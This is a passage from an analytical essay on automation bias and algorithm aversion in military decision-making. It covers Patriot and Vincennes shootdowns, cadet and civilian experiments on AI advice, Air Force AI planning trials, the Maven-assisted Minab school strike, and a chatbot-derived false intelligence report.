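These numbers create the same base-rate problem as screening for a rare disease. Suppose Patriot had wrongly classified one friendly flight in every 1,000 as a missile. It would have reported 41 false threats and nine real ones, so fewer than one warning in five would have been real. This estimate is optimistic because several batteries could track the same aircraft. If each of the 60 or so units had tracked every flight, they would have made almost 2.5 million classifications, and the same error rate would have produced nearly 2,500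 false threats.

The actual record was much better than that. Crews shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. But they engaged only 11 targets, so 18 percent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The count also leaves out any false threats that crews recognised in time.

In hospitals, a low base rate leads people to dismiss alarms. The Patriot crews made the opposite mistake and believed false ones, and the example above suggests why. Forty-one false threats among 60 units would be less than one per unit in a month. A nurse can learn in a single shift that most alarms are false, but few Patriot crews would have seen enough false threats to learn this from experience, so they would have had to learn it in training. They also had a strong reason to believe a warning, since ignoring a real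 missile could have killed them.

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. Its route took it towards the ship, and it did not answer radio warnings. The crew came to believe it was an F-14 fighter descending to attack.

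Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports the claim about the climb, but not the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft."

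| What the crew believed | What the ship's equipment showed |
|---|---|
| The aircraft was an F-14 | Aegis could not tell. The track was first labelled as an assumed enemy, and the crew then entered it as an F-14 |
| It was sending a military IFF code | A separate IFF unit picked up a military code at least once. Aegis recorded only the code that air traffic control had given Flight 655 |
| It was descending | Operators' consoles showed a steady climb. The large screens used by the captain could not show altitude |

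The military code did not come from Flight 655. The operator had pointed the IFF unit at Bandar Abbas, and someone had to move its search area by hand to follow the airliner. In unusual atmospheric conditions, the unit may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's intelligence linked this code to Iranian F-14s. The mistake therefore probably began when the crew attached a genuine reading to the wrong aircraft.

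The reports of a descent are harder to explain. One operator recalled an altitude of 12,000 feet when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away and 7,800 feet at 10 miles. The recordings show that it climbed from 8,400 to 12,950 feet between those points. Another crew member repeatedly announced that the aircraft was losing height. The senior air-warfare officer passed this on to the captain without checking the altitude on his console. The captain had learned of the threat about four minutes before he fired, and had less than a minute for the final decision.

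Part of the confusion may have come from track numbers. The airliner's track was first numbered 4474 and then 4131, and the old number later appeared in a British ship's data for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. A fire-control operator on the *Vincennes* called up track 4474 for five seconds. Two crew members recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the airliner, close to the other aircraft's 448 and well above the airliner's 380. The similarity could be a coincidence, and the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet, so a mix-up would not explain reported altitudes below 8,000 feet.

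The reviewers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered the ship's warnings. Both men were judging their own forces, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, so their views on blame deserve more caution than the ship's recordings.

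### Stress or organisation?

Doctors who assisted the *Vincennes* investigation suggested a psychological explanation called scenario fulfilment, in which people who are sure of what is happening may reject information that does not fit, especially under stress. The crew of USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft climbing. One of them judged it no threat, and another thought it was a flight carrying Muslim pilgrims. The *Sides* was not in a gun battle, so the difference between the two crews fits the theory, but the *Sides* crew also had different equipment and were not directly in the aircraft's path.

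The investigation also found organisational problems. Task force directives required ships to label every track originating in Iran as an assumed enemy, and Crist ordered a correction. The captain had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him, leaving air-defence coordination to a less experienced officer with only on-the-job training. Crist concluded that this removed a second check on the information reaching the captain. The recordings show that the new coordinator repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons when Aegis prompted for a choice of weapon.

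Stress may explain why someone misread the altitude, but the organisation of the crew helps explain why nobody corrected the mistake. The U.S. Department of Defense report does not establish which mattered more, and a single accident probably does not provide enough evidence to tell.

Hawley combines both kinds of explanation for what went wrong with Patriot. An Army general had asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's answer is that people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it fails. Bainbridge had made much the same argument about control rooms.

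Most of Hawley's criticism, however, concerns the Army. After 1991 it shortened training and staffed Patriot with less experienced crews. Soldiers repeated set drills to pass a certification and got little practice with ambiguous tracks. The Army then routinely transferred them before they became proficient. Developers and commanders claimed to meet the requirement for human control, but in his view this could mean little more than having someone at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

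Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has a personal stake in the diagnosis but did not construct it with hindsight. He reports that the Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. But crews were still making the same kind of mistake in 2017, when tests of new software departed from the script.

A later Army rule shows how hard it is to fix the problem by changing modes. According to Brookings, crews may now engage aircraft only in manual mode, but they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the F/A-18 was shot down because of a supposed ballistic missile. The rule would have protected neither aircraft, because it depends on correct classification.

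### Army and Navy practice

Aegis can also fire without human approval, but Kahn and colleagues argue that the Navy uses it differently. Several trained sailors help identify each track, even in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction. In their view, the Army's doctrine and training favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy's favoured decisions made by people, and both approaches led to fatal mistakes.

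The comparison is useful because the two systems are so similar, but the contrast may be less sharp than it seems. The same Navy manual told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the right IFF reply. A Navy crew following that advice could have made the Tornado mistake. The manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 that its crew had mistaken for a cruise missile. Both airmen survived, but Newdick reports that the ship almost shot down a second jet. A handful of accidents cannot show which service's approach is safer, particularly as soldiers and sailors face different threats.

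Kahn and colleagues also describe the *Vincennes* as a case of bias against automation. The official findings don't support this well. The crew too readily accepted one reading from the ship's equipment, the military code. The senior air-warfare officer missed the altitude on his console because he failed to look at it, not because he distrusted it.

### How far the civilian patterns fit

The Tornado accident resembles the commission errors that doctors made in experiments, except that the Patriot crew had less opportunity to notice the mistake. It also resembles Citigroup's mistaken order, because in both a technical fault produced information that looked meaningful to the person who had to decide. Citigroup's software replaced a missing price with minus 1, and Patriot treated a missing IFF reply as evidence of an enemy.

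If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, the closest civilian case is Knight Capital, where engineers trying to stop a fault activated it on seven more servers. In both accidents, people changed a system's settings without understanding how the system would respond. Teaching users to be more sceptical of a machine's advice would not have solved that problem.

The *Vincennes* case is closer to Air France 447, because in both, trained people under great stress failed to take in correct information from their instruments. The early F-14 label may also have anchored the crew's later judgments, as a first diagnosis can anchor a doctor's. Neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes the altitude error well, because Aegis gave no advice about what the aircraft was.

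Alert fatigue does not explain any of these accidents, since no crew dismissed a true warning. The evidence for deskilling is also weak. Hawley mostly complains that Patriot crews, like the Air France copilots, never acquired the skills they needed.

Lessons from finance help least with deciding when to stop an automated system. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from the fight, because missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to request permission. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

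## Do military users show the same errors in experiments?

Accidents show that crews sometimes follow a machine that is wrong, but not how often, because nobody keeps a full count of the errors that crews catch. Experiments can count both the errors people follow and the errors they catch. Few experiments have used military participants. The most useful, at West Point, measured how often future officers changed an answer to match wrong advice.

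### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The West Point experiment used a task from an earlier survey of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In the last five, the researchers hid one feature entirely.

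Participants received advice after answering in an average of eight out of nine rounds, and could then change their answer. The adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The researchers randomly chose the adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct, so even the "extensively tested" AI was right only about half the time.

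Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it more than people with none or a lot. They scored each participant's knowledge, familiarity and experience. Participants with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent at middle scores and fell to 16 percent at the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

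Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since the AI's advice may be right. The curve therefore shows who was most open to the advice, not who used it worst. The top of the curve is also based on few people, because three-quarters of participants scored below about a third of the scale. Participants who did badly during practice provide better evidence of how well people used the advice. Of their answer changes that either fixed or introduced an error, the share that fixed one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

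Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to follow the advice of a supposedly well-tested machine.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. In the paper's statistical model, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

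The two pairs of figures differ mainly because they divide by different numbers of rounds. The lower pair divides by all easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and nobody could have made this error. The totals confirm this, since the AI advised in about four-ninths of the cadets' 1,180 easy rounds, or 524, which is close to the published total of 516. The higher pair comes from the model, which uses only rounds with wrong advice. Those were about half of the easy rounds with advice, so the rates roughly double.

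Even the higher pair includes rounds in which the participant had already chosen the wrong answer, so the AI could not have misled them. Cadets were right in 77 percent of practice rounds and civilians in 52 percent. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that the two groups were equally accurate in the easy test rounds.

| Rounds counted | Cadets misled | Civilians misled |
|---|---|---|
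| All easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only rounds with wrong advice (model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only rounds with wrong advice where the first answer was right (estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The estimate is rough. If practice had raised the civilians' accuracy to 65 percent, the AI would have misled them about 28 percent of the time instead of 35, but the gap between the groups would still be wider than either published pair of figures implies.

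Part of the gap probably comes from skill at the task. Someone who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has a reason to reject the advice that someone who is guessing lacks. Cadets still made fewer errors after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The most experienced radiologists also resisted wrong advice better than beginners did.

The researchers' description of the adviser also affected the cadets more than the civilians. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing, while the civilians' rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. These rates are about half those in the paper's summary tables, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact rates. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to the cadets.

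Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to the description as well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given what the cadets knew, but the description did not predict whether the advice was right. Responding to such labels would help cadets if the label were accurate, but would mislead them if the testing had taken place under conditions different from those they face.

### Did nearly half of them reject good advice?

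The paper also reports algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the civilians'. The counts do not support the conclusion it draws from these figures, that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

The cadets' figure represents 229 of 516 rounds. The AI was right in about half of them, or 258. If the cadets had rejected its advice in all 229, they must have started with the wrong answer in at least 89 percent of the rounds in which the AI was right. That is very unlikely, because they were right in 77 percent of practice rounds. The figure almost certainly includes many rounds in which a cadet chose the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and kept it.

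The paper's definitions would produce this result. They count participants as following advice only if they change an answer to match it, so those who already agreed are not counted. A group that never changed an answer would score about 50 percent for algorithm aversion and zero for automation bias, even if its members had agreed with every correct recommendation. An algorithm aversion score of 44 or 45 percent therefore shows mainly that people seldom changed their answers.

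If the cadets were as accurate as they were during practice, the AI correctly contradicted them in only about 59 rounds, so at most 59 of the 229 were real rejections. The equivalent limit for civilians is about 382 of 718. The published totals are too imprecise to show whether the true rates are similar or very different. The experiment therefore can't establish whether cadets are as averse to algorithms as civilians, or whether aversion is a bigger problem than automation bias.

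Other evidence of aversion among military users is mostly anecdotal. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a pilot in tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### From cadets to serving officers

The finding that cadets made fewer commission errors is better supported, but it comes from an unusual group. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45 percent completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. These volunteers may have been more interested in AI than their classmates. Unlike the civilians, they were mostly men and mostly studying science or engineering.

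The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots were in wide use. The model adjusts for sex, age and background in AI, but not for year or country. Either difference might explain some of the gap, as might West Point's teaching, whose effect the experiment did not isolate.

Cadets in their early twenties are also an imperfect guide to serving officers, who have more experience but may have grown used to a particular system. The answers had no consequences for participants, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short to reproduce the long stretches of uneventful watching that Hawley blames for Patriot crews' mistakes. It also could not detect omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer.

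The AI's poor accuracy may matter most. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Users of a consistently accurate military system might therefore follow a larger share of its mistakes than the cadets did, although it would make fewer of them. Still, the cadet result is some evidence against the idea that military discipline makes people unusually deferential to machines.

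### Advice that nobody can check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more alarming result, but its participants were 135 people from a university sample and 423 recruited online, not soldiers. Researchers sometimes cite the paper in discussions of military AI.

The participants played drone operators. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but nobody told them that its advice was random.

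When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the university experiment and 67 percent online. In the university experiment, these reversals reduced accuracy from 72 to 54 percent. Those figures imply that people abandoned about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. They therefore had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but accuracy fell because most of the answers the robot challenged were right.

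The 53 percent is higher than the comparable estimates in the last row of the aircraft table, which are about 10 percent for cadets and 35 percent for civilians. A likely reason is that participants in the drone task could no longer see the image and had only their memory of it to check. Those who reversed their answers had initially been less confident (49 on a 100-point scale) than those who kept them (66). In the university experiment, they were no more confident after reversing, which suggests that they deferred to the robot without being convinced by it.

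The robot's human appearance was not the main cause. In the online experiment, participants reversed 65 percent of their answers even when a plain machine gave its opinion in a text box. They also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests with military and police personnel.

Another experiment did use cadets, who could not verify the advice they received. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in command-and-control exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to divide losses between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. About four million people would die in total if they sacrificed all the civilians, and about six million if they sacrificed all the soldiers.

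After the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 ended up where they had started. There was no correct answer, so this is evidence of influence, not error. Some cadets might have changed their minds simply because they were asked again, and there was no comparison group that reconsidered without advice. But the result makes it harder to treat resistance to advice as a fixed trait of cadets. They may be more open to advice on questions of judgment than when they can check a physical detail such as an aircraft's tail.

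### What officers say they trust

Only one of these studies involved senior officers, and it surveyed their opinions rather than testing their decisions. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated their trust in a series of imaginary military AI systems. Lushenko randomly varied features such as purpose, precision, human control and the number of civilians killed to find out which ones affected the ratings.

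On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of civilian deaths lowered officers' trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Officers trusted the most precise systems 0.11 more than moderately precise ones. They trusted systems with control shared between people and machine 0.09 more than fully autonomous systems, and also more than manually operated ones. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with none. Trust depended little on whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had it.

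Lushenko argues that this contradicts scholars who claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. The officers were selective about what they would want from a system. But the scenarios gave each system's precision and the number of civilian deaths, whereas an officer approving a target has to judge whether a particular recommendation is right.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested AI on tasks closer to real staff work in a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the second, in summer 2025, software matched weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that an algorithm took roughly eight seconds to produce ten options, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the algorithm's options were workable. In Claude's example, a tool might choose a weapon with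 an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds.

Official accounts of the same trial were more enthusiastic. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the machines generated 30 times more options than the human teams, a much larger difference than ten options against three. According to BABL AI's *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy in Battle Management*, the machines were about as accurate as people and might exceed 90 percent with small adjustments. Two companies' tools produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, more than any staff could review.

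The third trial, in September 2025, tested tools from six companies against military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain on problems that included planning an airstrike and protecting a disabled ship. The Air Force judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human plans. The human plans took about 19 minutes to produce. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the machines were up to 90 percent faster, which would mean about two minutes.

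The comparison sets the best of six tools against the human plans as a whole, and the organisers had deliberately made the problems difficult for people. Most participants knew air operations but had to plan for other domains too, working under pressure and from about 20 pages of unfamiliar material. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, said that the company behind the best tool had standardised the data and adjusted the spreadsheets beforehand. He also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The staff would probably have done better on familiar problems with their usual equipment. Newer tools would probably do better too, and DefenseScoop reported that another DASH wargame in May 2026 showed that AI could significantly improve command and control.

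These figures describe the plans that people and machines produced, not how often people accepted a bad machine plan or rejected a good one, but they do give a sense of how hard useful review would be. If staff replaced every plan they rejected with one of their own, then on the September figures they would have to be more than 35 times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one to raise the share of viable plans above 97 percent.

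If they could ask the tool for another plan instead, the standard would be much lower. They would only need to be more likely to reject a bad plan than a good one, provided the second plan was as likely to be viable as any other. That condition would not hold for faults the tool repeats. A tool that ignored the cloud in its first plan, for example, would probably ignore it in the next.

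## What have AI targeting and intelligence tools shown in war?

Armed forces have used AI to find and choose targets in several wars, but they publish little about how their staff work with it. Most of the public evidence comes from journalists who spoke to anonymous officials or described unpublished reviews. These reports can show that a mistake happened, and often how. They are much weaker evidence of automation bias, because showing that people relied too much on a machine requires knowing what it recommended, how accurate it usually was and what those people would have done without it.

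### From sensor to strike

The American software company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to plan strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, describes the system's two main parts. Computer-vision algorithms, trained on drone video and other images, pick out objects such as vehicles. A single display merges these detections with radar, satellite and text data.

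Staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging on Maven's display, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Maven can suggest targets and help staff work out how to hit them, including the munitions and fuel required. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. A commander then decides whether to strike.

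Accounts of the language model's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war against Iran. Albergotti writes that language models are not yet capable of making targeting decisions. Both could be true, because suggesting a target is different from deciding on it. But an officer who starts from a suggested target may judge it differently from one who starts with raw intelligence.

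The AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets. A fixed target, such as a military base, usually comes from a list that US Central Command has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Albergotti's sources say reviewers would look at such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if something seemed odd, could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. An accurate database entry therefore matters more for a fixed target than Maven's ability to recognise objects.

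The best-known figures on how accurately Maven identifies objects are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Computer vision has improved since then, so the current system may do considerably better. Reports from the Iran war do not update these figures because they give the number of targets struck rather than the share Maven identified correctly.

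If Maven were still right only 60 percent of the time, an analyst who accepted 95 percent of its correct identifications would have to reject more than two-thirds of the wrong ones to match the 84 percent accuracy of analysts working alone. This assumes a choice between two options, as in the formula at the start. None of the car buyers or doctors compared there rejected quite that large a share of wrong advice. A commander might still accept lower accuracy in exchange for Maven's speed.

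The Pentagon still made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it long-term status. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The intended target appears to have been a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. By late September the United States had not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of Central Command had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

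The school building had once been part of the base. According to the legal and policy site Just Security, the two were separated sometime between 2013 and 2016. Someone put up a fence, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. The school also had an online presence for years. American target data still labelled the building as part of the base.

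An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder, summarising an investigation in the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that analysts reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and a congressional watchdog pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

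Reports differ on how old the intelligence was. The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery was seven years old. Yuan (2026), summarising CNN's reporting for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes information from ten years earlier. The difference matters because a 2018 satellite image already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If the imagery was seven years old, it probably showed a school, and someone either didn't look closely or trusted the database label more than the picture.

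In July, CNN's sources said that both databases, MIDB and MARS, contained warnings that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets. According to Yuan's summary, Pentagon leaders had been pressing for targets, and staff had time to update only those that seemed most threatening, such as missile launchers and aircraft. The base at Minab was a lower priority.

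*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's rate was one target every 86 seconds, more than twice the average for the month. Reviewers therefore had to finish checking a very large number of targets at once, but 86 seconds is not the time they had for each one, because many people could check targets in parallel and had begun before the war.

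*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation into the Pentagon's unpublished review. The Pentagon had cut the staff whose main job was to protect civilians by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

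| Opportunity to catch the error | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| An analyst noticed the school in 2019 | The note stayed in a tool with no link to the target database |
| Analysts reviewed the building several times | Nobody updated its entry |
| Both databases carried warnings about old information | Senior commanders bypassed them |
| Commanders could order a separate check of the intelligence | It is unclear whether they did |
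| Civilian-harm staff could examine the site | None did |
| Staff planned strikes with Maven | Maven did not flag the old intelligence |

Most of these accounts rest on anonymous sources, and several articles retell the same few investigations, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The Pentagon could settle many of the details by publishing its review, which was still unpublished in October. According to members of Congress, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April.

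### Human error, institutional failure or over-reliance?

In an article of 18 March, Albergotti rejected early speculation that AI was to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed the analysts who compile target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even a simple internet search could have found the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

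This is a good argument for giving analysts better search tools, but it doesn't show what Maven contributed. American forces were already using Maven, and it did not catch the error. Later reporting also makes it harder to rule out the software as a contributing cause. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person made the final decision, but automation bias could still have influenced that decision.

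In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) argues that the Pentagon is to blame because it had a deeply flawed process for selecting targets and had abandoned a programme designed to prevent such errors. The programme began in 2022 and led to the hiring of about 166 people. American forces had made similar mistakes without attributing them to AI, including a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people. Crootof also cites research finding that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan.

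Crootof wrote in April, and later reports about bypassed warnings and the size of the staff cuts support her case. Her case has a gap, though, because the database entry was already wrong when the civilian-harm programme was at full strength, and the programme did not correct it. A larger team might have noticed the school when planners prepared an actual strike, but that is not certain. Her historical example of automation bias is also doubtful, because she blames Aegis for the F-14 label that the crew of the *Vincennes* entered themselves.

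By September, Bloomberg had reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's review saw over-reliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's newsletter, which is openly hostile to the Trump administration, ran a headline saying the Pentagon "blames AI", which overstates the findings. The most specific evidence of this over-reliance is that some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies."

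If staff skipped a check because Maven had raised no concern, they made the same kind of omission error as pilots whose automation failed silently. Automation bias at Minab is therefore plausible, but the public evidence does not show it. Time pressure and a shortage of reviewers could explain a skipped check without misplaced trust in software. The commanders who bypassed the database warnings had reason to know that the information was old, so they cannot simply have assumed that a machine had checked it.

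Bypassing those warnings was closer to the opposite error. The warnings worked like the soft warnings at Citigroup, which a trader could dismiss all at once. CNN's sources describe a deliberate choice to save time, not a habit, so alert fatigue is a poor explanation. But if most of the lower-priority targets carried the same warning, it would have given commanders little help to work out which were dangerous to strike.

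All three explanations can be partly right. An old database created the error, the Pentagon had weakened the checks that might have caught it, and some staff may have relied on Maven for a job that Palantir says was not Maven's. The evidence is strongest for the database and weakest for over-reliance, which depends on what particular people believed at the time.

### Changes after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir responded by making dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building has a civilian use. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

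A made-up example suggests why such a check could be worthwhile even if it is often wrong. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 planned targets are really civilian buildings, and that the software flags four of those five but also 5 percent of the genuine military targets. It would flag about 54 targets, four of them correctly, and miss one civilian building. Analysts would have to rule out about 50 false alarms, but they could look closely at 54 targets much more easily than at 1,000.

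That remaining building might now be in more danger. Some staff already expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence when it had no such function, and they have more reason to expect it now. If they look less carefully at the 946 targets without a flag, the new check will catch some errors and make others more likely. To measure the effect, Central Command would have to plant known errors among its targets in an exercise and count how many of them staff find with and without the software.

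The changes also leave the original fault partly in place. Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a wrong entry stays wrong until a person changes it. In a July letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens after they do. Better strike-planning software does not answer these questions, which concern why the 2019 note had no effect.

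Secrecy may also slow learning. Cohen's sources say Central Command shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, even though commanders still carrying out strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes. By early July, nobody had ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual in-depth review of the strike. An American official disputed the criticism, saying that the independent investigation replaced that review and that the failures went back years. French investigators, by comparison, published a full account of the loss of Air France 447 that every airline could read.

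### A false report about a Chinese ship

The clearest case of a person accepting a wrong answer from AI during the war involved a chatbot. In spring 2026, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen first reported the episode for CNN in September, citing four people familiar with it (*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026).

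An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other report.

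Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's part in the report and called the operation off. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war."

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify where the ship was going. It is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used, whether the analyst checked the answer against the manifest, and what made officials look again. The reason for the second look matters most to anyone hoping to repeat the success, because it would show whether a standard procedure caught the error, though very late, or the military was lucky that one official happened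 to be suspicious.

Automation bias is a plausible explanation for the analyst's error, and it is better supported here than at Minab. The chatbot gave a specific wrong answer, a trained person passed it on, and the consequences were serious enough to justify a careful check. But the public account omits how reliable the chatbot had been and whether the analyst could have spotted the mistake from the available documents, so it does not prove that the analyst trusted the chatbot too much.

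If the commanders made a mistake, it was of a different kind. Officials discovered the use of AI only when they examined the report, so the people preparing to board the ship probably thought they were relying on a human analyst. If so, they could not have been relying too much on a machine, because they did not know one had produced the claim. The report's formatting removed a clue that might have made them more careful, much as a citation on the right topic reassured the doctors in Chanda's experiment.

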